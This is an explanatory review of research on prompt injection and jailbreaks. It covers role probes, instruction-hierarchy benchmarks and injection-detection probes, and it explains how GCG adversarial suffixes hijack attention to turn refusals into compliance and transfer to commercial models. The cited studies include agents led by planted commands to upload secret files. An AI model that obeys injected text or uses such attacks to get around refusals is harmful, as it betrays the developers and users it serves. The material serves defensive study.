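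Rounding is a more basic limit, because the theorem concerns real numbers and computers store weights with a limited number of digits. That leaves only finitely many possible settings, and a finite set has no volume, so the theorem's negligible set, read strictly, could contain every model anyone has ever run. The evidence for real models therefore comes from experiments, which mostly agree with the theorem. Von Strauss found no collisions in the Llama 3 and Qwen models he tested at full precision or with internal activations rounded to 8 bits, but he found a few at 4 bits. His proof that training preserves injectivity also doesn't cover some common practices, such as clipping gradients and updating weights at low precision.

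Rounding also makes exact equality useless as a test of a model that a company runs for many customers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup>, subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, and gets 0. The order of operations changes the result, and on a typical server the order depends on how many requests it processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. Someone who sees a tiny difference in the probabilities for two emails can't tell whether the text or the server's load caused it.

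### From hidden states to control probabilities

Different hidden states could still lead to equal next-token probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, needed to rule this out because they wanted to recover a system prompt from data a model generated under it, which is possible only if different prompts produce different outputs. In an appendix, they sketch how to extend the theorem to next-token probabilities. The model's final steps are also real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one choice of weights under which the two prompts lead to different probabilities. They choose the last matrix so that the model favours a different token after each prompt. They note that the extension inherits all the caveats of the original theorem, including the one about rounding.

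This extension covers the whole distribution over next tokens, but a control probability combines the probabilities of many tokens, so it could stay the same while the distribution changes. For example, the model might assign "I'm" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.30 after one email, and 0.50 and 0.40 after another. If these are the only ways to begin a refusal, the probability of a refusal is 0.90 in both cases.

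The same method of proof seems to close this gap. The difference between the refusal probabilities under two texts is a real-analytic function of the weights, because it only adds and subtracts next-token probabilities. Hu and colleagues construct weights for which the two texts favour different tokens. If one of those tokens starts a refusal and the other starts a compliant answer, the difference is not zero at those weights, so it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The argument should also work for a tool call, because its probability comes from multiplying and adding the probabilities of finitely many tokens.

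In the idealised setting, exact equality of control probabilities fails for almost all weights, even without an attack. An extra blank line at the end of an email is enough to change the probabilities. Any such model violates noninterference, and it also violates the strict form of Semantic-Faithful Control as soon as two different texts count as equivalent. Even a model that no text could stop from refusing would violate both definitions, so a violation is not evidence that an attacker can do anything. Pant and colleagues cite successful adversarial suffixes to support their assumption that the effects of untrusted text do not all cancel, but much weaker evidence would be enough.

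### Influence and flips on one scale

The theorems guarantee a difference but give no minimum size for it. One way to measure the size is the refusal margin, which *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) defines for models that take spoken input. Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's outputs for the first token of the answer are scores z<sub>t</sub>, one for each token t. Let R be the set of tokens that usually open a refusal and C the set that usually open a compliant answer. The margin is

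$$G=\log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}.$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing. The first token can be a good guide to whether the full answer is a refusal. In one of the audio models, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". The first token is a poorer guide for reasoning models, where the choice between refusing and complying may come later in the output.

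If the answer must begin with a token from one of the two sets, the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e<sup>−G</sup>). The numbers below are invented and describe a model that receives a harmful request alone, then with ordinary text, then with a hostile string.

| Added text | Margin | Probability of refusing | More likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Ordinary text | 2.6 | 0.93 | Refuse |
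| Hostile string | −0.5 | 0.38 | Comply |

Both additions influence the decision, but only the hostile string flips it. The ordinary text lowers the margin by 0.4, and a flip needs a drop of more than 3.0. With random sampling, the smaller drop makes the model comply about 7 times in 100 instead of 5. Ordinary text could just as well raise the margin.

Control-path exposure and injectivity hold equally for the ordinary text and the hostile string. To predict whether the decision will flip, one must know the initial margin and how far the attacker's text can move it, and neither theorem provides that information.

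An experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that earlier text can change a real model's hidden state without changing its output, though the output was an ordinary prediction and not a control decision. They placed 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia before the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", but each passage produced a different hidden state at the last position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 6.2 apart in the final layer, while the threshold for counting two states as the same was one millionth.

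In the test described earlier, Pant and colleagues checked whether injections affected refusals. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful part under all five injections, which were the fake administrator's message, a role override, a long run of priming examples, a gradual escalation and a fictional persona. Some answers opened with an added caution, and some worded the refusal differently. Pant and colleagues treat such changes only as evidence of control-path exposure, and rely on other researchers' work for cases of refusals turning into compliance.

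The test is weak evidence even of exposure. The baseline was an investment question with no harmful request, and a good assistant should answer differently when someone adds one. Harmless text of the same length would have made a better comparison, and the refusal margin would have shown whether any injection brought the models closer to complying. Pant and colleagues also conclude that safety training changes only behaviour and leaves in place a weakness that both models share. Their reason is that Llama had more of that training than Mistral, yet its internal representations looked the same. But Mistral also refused all five times, and they measured hidden states only in Llama.

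## How models infer who is speaking

Untrusted text influences any useful model, so a model needs to tell whose words it is processing if it is to obey the developer and read the council page without obeying it. The role tags provide this information at the input. The model might lose it in later layers, or keep it but give more weight to other clues, such as whether the text sounds like a user. It might also identify the source correctly and follow the page anyway. All of these failures produce the same unwanted email, so researchers have examined the hidden states for information about where the text came from.

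### Role probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. If they train a probe for roles on real conversations, it might learn to recognise questions and show nothing about the tags, because the text inside user tags also reads like a user's questions and requests.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the tags. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped each passage in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning and its reply. At each layer, they trained a linear probe that takes a token's hidden state and gives a probability for each role. They excluded the hidden states of the tags, so the probe could learn only how a tag affects the hidden states of the tokens after it. They call the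 probability that a token belongs to the user its "Userness", and use similar names for the other roles.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text outside its training data and also identified the roles in real conversations. One test used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning tokens an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the same tokens had an average probability of 2% of being user text (Userness).

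The probe had learned only from tags, but it also responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style move the hidden states in overlapping directions, and that style moves them further.

### User-style text in a tool result

To test the case that matters for prompt injection, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations with messages written by real users and put them inside tool tags. They did this with four models. These are the averages for the users' words at a middle layer:

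| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in tool tags stays between 76% and 88%, whereas it would be close to zero if the tags alone determined the probe's output. Results at other layers are similar.

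Ye and colleagues' results show that style outweighs the tag along the directions their probes use, though another direction might still carry the tag. Their conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations is too strong. The probes could not have learned to tell the tags apart on neutral text unless the hidden states recorded the tags, and moving the users' words into tool tags does raise their Toolness.

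High Userness is sometimes correct. An assistant that summarises a support transcript has to recognise which lines the customer wrote, even though the whole transcript is a tool result. The mistake would be to obey those lines as if the assistant's own user had written them.

### Does role confusion cause attacks to succeed?

Ye and colleagues next tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a file of secrets. Some templates claimed the command came from the user, while others attributed it to a tool or gave no source. In each of 1,000 trials, they hid a randomly chosen version in a Wikipedia page that an agent had to summarise. They measured the average Userness of the command's own tokens and grouped the trials by it. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

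The relationship also held among templates that claimed the same role. In Ye and colleagues' regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. But all 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack even with plain injections.

These results don't show that Userness causes the attacks to succeed. Changing the template changes the command's Userness, but it also changes the surrounding text, which could affect the model's decision in other ways. The evidence from forged reasoning has the same limitation. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the forgeries in plainer prose with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style clearly mattered, but its effect might not have depended on the states that the probe measures.

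A better test changes the hidden state and keeps the text the same. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with a related notion of role. They placed the same command in a user's message either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. A probe distinguished the two roles in Qwen2.5 7B with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks were paired with the opposite role from the one in training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one role scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

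Yu and colleagues then subtracted part of the hidden state along the direction that separates instructions from data. In a controlled test, this reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without affecting accuracy on ordinary tasks. It had no clear effect on a smaller model.

This is causal evidence, but the direction seems to encode more than the role. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues took a request for the weather and a request for a sum, and swapped only the component of their hidden states along this direction. In layers 18 to 22, the swap changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases. Both requests were genuine instructions, so swapping this component should have made little difference if the direction encoded only the role.

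Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how much injected text resembled a system prompt internally, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for attacks that failed. On Gemma, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757. The association between this resemblance and attack success therefore extends beyond the models Ye and colleagues tested, though it is weak on Gemma.

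Measuring how far attention had moved away from the trusted task identified successful attacks better, with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.887. Role confusion may be one part of a broader change in what text the model uses.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

The role tags should also settle conflicts between the developer and the user. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn only in training which of the two takes precedence.

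*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six older models had learned to put the system prompt above the user. In a typical case, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The study combined 100 tasks with six such pairs of constraints and ran each pair twice, swapping which constraint was in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 cases. The models followed a single constraint 75–91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the worst model (Qwen 7B) followed the system prompt's in 9.6% of cases on average, and the best (GPT-4o mini) in 45.8%.

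Social cues had more effect than message roles. Geng and colleagues put both constraints in a single user message and attributed one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among answers that satisfied exactly one constraint, GPT-4o mini followed the majority's 77.8% of the time, whereas it had followed the system prompt's only 47.5% of the time in the earlier test. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that wording can outweigh tags. But users normally decide the length of a blog post, so the test may be weak evidence about conflicts over security.

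Models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that these judges tend to prefer answers that follow the user but violate the system prompt. On a set of examples with many conflicts between the user and the system prompt, most judges did worse than random guessing.

To measure the effect of the role itself, researchers need to know which constraint a model would follow if both came from the same person. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for eight models and 41 pairs of constraints. Putting one constraint in the system prompt instead of the user's message raised the rate at which Gemma 4 31B followed it by 45 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the rate by 29 points. This is the reverse of the intended effect, and it may have happened because the user's constraint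 was next to the task.

More recent models can do far better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt over the user in 98.3% of cases, with different kinds of conflict weighted equally. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on conflicts between the user and a tool result, even when the system prompt contained no warning about tool results. Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public, scored 95.6% on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and 93.0% on those between the user and a tool result. Qwen 3 235B scored only 5.4% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool.

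Geng and colleagues' findings therefore apply to particular models, not to every aligned model. The high scores are also limited evidence, because McCauley and colleagues generated the injections from templates rather than searching for ones that would work against a specific model.

High scores also don't prove that a model tracks the source of an instruction. Ye and colleagues suspect that models mostly resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, and the averages in *IH-Benchmark* partly support this. Models resisted 80.3% of instructions in tool results to disclose information, but only 49.8% of instructions to change the format of the answer, for example by switching its language. A model that relied on the source should resist both, while one that relied on recognising attacks would more often follow the harmless-looking formatting instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every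 attempt of both kinds, which is better evidence that it tracks the source.

### A bound on recovering the source

Pant and colleagues argue that no method can recover the source perfectly from the model's shared representations. Suppose a piece of text is equally likely to be trusted or untrusted, and an observer sees only its representation z, which could be an embedding or a hidden state. Let P(z) be the probability of z for trusted text and Q(z) its probability for untrusted text. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

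$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The lowest error rate that any observer can achieve is

$$\text{error}=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose that there are only three words, with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Trusted text | Untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| must | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 |
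| price | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, so the lowest possible error is 35%. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for "must" and "untrusted" for "price". For "the", both guesses are equally good.

Pant and colleagues measured the overlap in real text by comparing published system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. They split the text into tokens with the tokenizers of three models. To calculate the frequency overlap, they took the smaller of each token's two relative frequencies and added these up over all tokens. The result equals 1 − TV, so half of it, shown in the last column, is the lowest possible error for an observer who sees one token.

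| Tokenizer | Share of system-prompt vocabulary also in user messages | Frequency overlap | Lowest error from one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 82.3% | 0.547 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 65.7% | 0.517 | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.5% | 0.519 | 26% |

Even a single token therefore lets an observer name the source correctly about three times in four.

### Whole sequences and reserved tags

A model processes whole sequences, so small differences in word frequency add up. If someone draws 100 words independently from one of the two distributions in the invented example, the best guess at which distribution they used will be wrong less than once in 2,000 tries. Real words are not independent, but the same principle lets a reader tell a system prompt from a shopping list even though both contain "the".

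An attacker can remove this advantage by imitating the developer's style or copying the developer's exact words. Pant and colleagues' bound also applies to text an adversary has chosen, and the lowest possible error approaches 50% as the two distributions become more alike. A model therefore cannot reliably identify the source from wording alone.

The tags provide separate evidence. Pant and colleagues object that attackers can forge them, since markers belong to the same vocabulary as everything else. Attackers can forge delimiters made of ordinary characters, and they can forge reserved tokens if an application's software turns a marker typed by a stranger into the real token. If the software instead encodes the typed marker as ordinary characters, only the software can insert a reserved token. The complete token sequence then identifies the source of every message, so TV is 1 and the lowest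 possible error is zero, however many words the messages share.

The injectivity theorem also covers sequences that differ only in their tags. If nobody can forge the tags, then for almost all weights a hidden state that occurs inside a tool result never occurs inside a system prompt, so the lowest possible error is again zero. This counts against Pant and colleagues' assumption that the hidden states of trusted and untrusted text overlap.

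Pant and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a model with separate states could not process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because two sets of points can lie in the same space without sharing any points.

An ideal observer could therefore identify the source of the text, but the model itself may not use this information, because the differences that reveal it can be far too small to affect the model's later layers.

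### The measurements by layer

To show that the hidden states of system prompts and user messages overlap, Pant and colleagues compared 300 of each in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the hidden states over each text and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of vectors that is zero if both sets come from the same distribution.

| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
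| MMD | 0.606 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.755 |

Pant and colleagues take the decline after layer 8 to mean that the model partly separates instructions from user text and then fails to maintain the separation. But the two collections also differ in topic and style, so the measurement can't show how much of the distance comes from the source. A system prompt for a coding assistant and a question about holidays would give different hidden states even if the same person had written both. Ye and colleagues put identical text in different tags, which is a much better way to measure the effect of the source.

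A moderate MMD does not show that the distributions overlap either, because two sets of vectors can have no point in common and still have an MMD well below its maximum, particularly if each set is spread out. Averaging over a whole text also discards the state at the last position before the answer, which matters most for the control decision.

### Recording an attack and obeying it

A model's hidden states can encode the presence of an injection even when the model obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it. They tested eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts not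 seen in training.

Dong and colleagues used another language model to rewrite injections until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and the existing probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.999. Gupta and Tembey cite the same work's analysis of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had received an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

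Detecting an attack is different from identifying the source of the text, and a probe can score well by using the wrong clues. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work in which injection probes relied on a text's length, position or source dataset. Dong and colleagues reduced this risk by testing in unfamiliar settings. Their probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks.

They then used the probes to decide when to insert a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The warning itself accounted for part of the drop, but the hidden states contained enough information to show when the model needed it. For these attacks, at least, the weakness was in how the models used that information to decide what to do.

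A probe can predict a model's decision accurately without showing how to change it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from the hidden state whether the system prompt or the user would win, with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes). Predictions based only on which constraints and styles the prompt contained reached 80%. They then tried to make the model follow the system prompt by adding a vector to its hidden states. On four kinds of conflict, adding the average of four probe directions raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%.

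## How universal suffixes turn refusal into compliance

Only someone who controls the computer running a model can add a vector to its hidden states. An adversarial suffix changes the hidden states through text alone, which is all that most attackers can supply. Research on these suffixes has focused on one decision, whether to refuse a harmful request, and on one search method, which dates from July 2023.

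### The 2023 attack

People wrote most earlier jailbreak prompts by hand, and automatic searches had worked poorly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a string to place after it.

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that raises the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has started this way usually goes on to give the harmful content. They include the restatement because a search that targeted agreement alone might find a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead.

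Let q be a harmful request, σ the suffix and a<sub>q</sub> the agreeing opening for that request. The search tries to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\sigma)=-\sum_{q}\log p(a_q\mid q\|\sigma).$$

Raising the probability of the compliant opening from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers a request's loss from 6.9 to 0.7. This would normally lower the refusal margin too, since the margin compares refusing openings with compliant ones. The total loss is summed over many requests, so it is low only if the same suffix works on most of them.

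Unlike the pixels of an image, the tokens in a suffix can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. GCG uses the gradient, which estimates how changing each token would affect the loss, to pick promising replacements. It then tries some of them on the model and keeps the best. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an outsider can run the search only on open models.

Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to find one suffix, then tested it on 100 others. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna 7B, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, and on 84% for Llama 2 7B. Both models normally refused such requests.

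### How many requests one suffix unlocks

"Universal" describes the range of requests on which a given suffix works. It says nothing about how rare such suffixes are among all strings.

The new requests in the 2023 test came from AdvBench, the same collection as the 25 requests used in the search. AdvBench is repetitive. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out that 25 of its original requests contain the word "bomb", so they tested suffixes on five sets of requests, some on very different subjects, such as hate speech and vaccination. On models aligned only by fine-tuning on example answers, suffixes that worked on the search requests usually also worked on the new ones, though clearly less often on one of the five sets.

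A search over many requests selects for universal suffixes, but suffixes found using only one request also generalise, which is more surprising. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each using a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded the answers, and a suffix's universality score was the share of requests on which it succeeded.

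Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The average also varied between models. In a smaller comparison with ten search requests per model, suffixes from the standard search worked on an average of 11% of requests for Gemma 2 2B, 35% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether a suffix works also depends on the request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tried them on the other requests. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes and others to hardly any. Some suffixes failed on the request used to find them but worked on others, which suggests that a suffix is not always specific to the request it was made for.

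### Cutting the path from the suffix

To find out how the suffixes work, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma 2 2B and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the softmax weights exactly zero, and counted how many attacks failed.

Blocking attention from the suffix to the closing template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to the answer tokens stopped them only occasionally. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model begins its answer, at the same positions that Zhao and colleagues found important for refusal.

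The suffix changes more than the first few words of the response. Blocking the path might have stopped attacks only by preventing the agreeing opening, so Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and repeated the test. Without the block, the suffixes made the model more likely to continue with harmful content than a meaningless string did. With the block, most of the attacks still failed, even with the agreeing opening in place.

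Blocking a path can also break a model in ways unrelated to the attack, so the reverse experiment is useful. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They copied the attention outputs at the closing template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed attack's text. The model then complied in most cases. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer raised compliance slightly further.

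Together, these experiments show that the information at a few trusted positions is nearly always necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let y<sub>j</sub> be the vector that position j contributes, added up over all attention heads, and let Y be the sum of these vectors. The dominance score of a group of positions S is

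$$D_S=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{j\in S}y_j\bigr)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The score measures how far the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total, as a share of the total's length. The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers:

| Source | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 0.75 |
| Harmful request | (0.5, −1) | 0.125 |
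| Everything else | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| Total | (4, 0) | 1 |

A large contribution can get a low score if it is mostly perpendicular to the direction being measured, as the request's is here. This makes the score more informative than the attention weight, which does not reflect the content of the vector being weighted.

Ben-Tov and colleagues appended GCG suffixes and five other kinds of text to the same 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, insistent demands for a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others, including the handwritten jailbreak, and the request's own dominance almost disappeared. The researchers call this hijacking.

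More universal suffixes tended to dominate the attention output more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was strongest in layer 20, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The pattern held even when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. The best suffixes seem to share high dominance, but some failed suffixes had it too, so it doesn't guarantee success.

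The researchers also tried to stop the attack by weakening this effect. They selected the largest 1% of attention weights from the user's text to the closing template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their original values. The method needs no extra training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
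| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most one percentage point, and scores on a test of helpfulness by about two. This is good evidence that strong attention to the user's text at those positions helps cause the jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that the defence would last, because the suffixes came from searches on unprotected models. An adaptive attack would search for suffixes that work with the defence switched on.

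### Strings placed before the request

Attention takeover may be specific to suffixes. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) searched for strings to put before the request and found that these prefixes also work. Prefixes succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B and 71% on Mistral 7B, compared with 45% and 94% for suffixes. In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the harmful request than to the prefix.

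This limits the attention account but doesn't refute it. Eddoubi and colleagues measured average attention weights from the answer's tokens, not dominance at the closing template tokens. Also, because later positions attend to earlier ones, a string placed before the request can change the request's own hidden states, which a suffix cannot do. The model may then attend to the request as usual but get altered information from it.

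### The refusal direction

The attention results show where the suffix acts, but not what it removes. A likely answer comes from an earlier discovery. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the hidden states that 13 open chat models produced for harmful and harmless requests. The models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. At a given layer and template token, with n requests of each kind, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

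$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}}h-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmless}}h.$$

For each model, the researchers chose the layer and token at which this vector had the clearest effect on refusal. The models stopped refusing many harmful requests when the researchers removed the component along this vector from the hidden states, and refused harmless requests when they added the vector. With the vector added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for the physical benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

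Arditi and colleagues then took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and compared 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The hidden state at the last position pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request was alone or had the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the hidden state looked much like the one for a harmless request.

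The researchers also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This would be expected because softmax weights add up to 1, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request. If the request's weight in a head drops from 0.8 to 0.2, its contribution through that head drops to a quarter, even though the request hasn't changed.

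Arditi and colleagues stress that they tested only one model and one suffix in this part of their work. Later results make their finding more convincing. The dominance scores show that the request also loses influence in Gemma 2 2B. Ball and colleagues found that, on four other models, the most successful suffixes greatly reduced alignment with the refusal direction, while the least successful barely changed it.

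The single direction is still a simplification. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) attacked Llama 2 7B and concluded that refusal is spread over many layers and positions. This is compatible with the blocking experiments, which cut attention to the template tokens in every layer at once. But how easily a search finds an attack is only indirect evidence of where a model computes its decision.

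### Recognising harm without refusing

The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading, since Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They found that a suffix suppressed this direction, but they mention earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results could both hold if models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and Zhao and colleagues found evidence that they do.

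A suffix comes after the request, and attention never uses later positions, so the suffix can't change the hidden states at the request's tokens. Anything the model has computed there about the request's harmfulness remains. The suffix can only affect whether that information reaches the positions where the answer begins, and what effect it has there.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They treat a prompt's embeddings as continuous quantities. Let g be the direction in which a small change moves the model fastest from refusing towards answering. Let U be the set of directions that change how the model interprets the harmful meaning, and let P<sub>U</sub>g be the part of g that lies in U. The remainder is what they call a refusal-escape direction:

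$$R=g-P_Ug.$$

If R is zero, a small change can weaken the refusal only by changing the perceived harm. This would be a local analogue of Semantic-Faithful Control, in which refusal depends on the harmful meaning and not on its presentation. If R is not zero, some small change can weaken the refusal without changing the perceived harm.

Chen and colleagues argue that removing R completely may conflict with being useful. Their proof, like that of the injectivity theorem, relies on the rigidity of real-analytic functions. The same attention and feed-forward layers process both harmful and harmless prompts. If these layers cancel R exactly throughout a region of harmful prompts, analyticity determines their behavior across a larger connected region that includes harmless ones. If good answers to the harmless prompts require different behavior, no setting of the weights can achieve both exact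 cancellation and good answers.

The theorem assumes, but doesn't establish, that the two requirements differ in a real model. It also covers only exact cancellation. A model with a tiny R everywhere would violate the condition but might still refuse every harmful prompt that anyone could type.

The experiments used five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks, including GCG. Each combination of model and attack had 100 pairs, each made up of a refused prompt and its successful jailbreak. For each pair, the experiments moved step by step from the refused prompt's embeddings to the jailbreak's. Many pairs flipped from refusal to answering within the first 5% of the path, at points that correspond to no real text. Nearly all of the movement towards answering was along R.

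For suffixes, this last result follows largely from the set-up. Chen and colleagues estimated U from the original prompt, so their method counts any change at an added position as leaving the perceived harm unchanged. A suffix changes only added positions. The result is more informative for attacks that reword the request.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't compute gradients on a commercial model can search for a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues did this with Vicuna and a similar family of open models. They counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and reported success on 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for GPT-4 is 53.6%. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4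 with 8.0%.

Counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes works makes transfer look more reliable than it is for a single suffix. The best individual suffixes of ordinary length had success rates of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Meade and colleagues tested transfer more widely, on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. In their title, "universal" describes a suffix that works on every model, rather than one that works on many requests. They subtracted the rate of harmful answers without a suffix from the rate with one. They used a classifier to judge the answers, whereas the 2023 study had looked for certain phrases.

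The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. The average increase in harmful answers was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes found on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B didn't work on the other. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, to which OpenAI may have added protection in the meantime.

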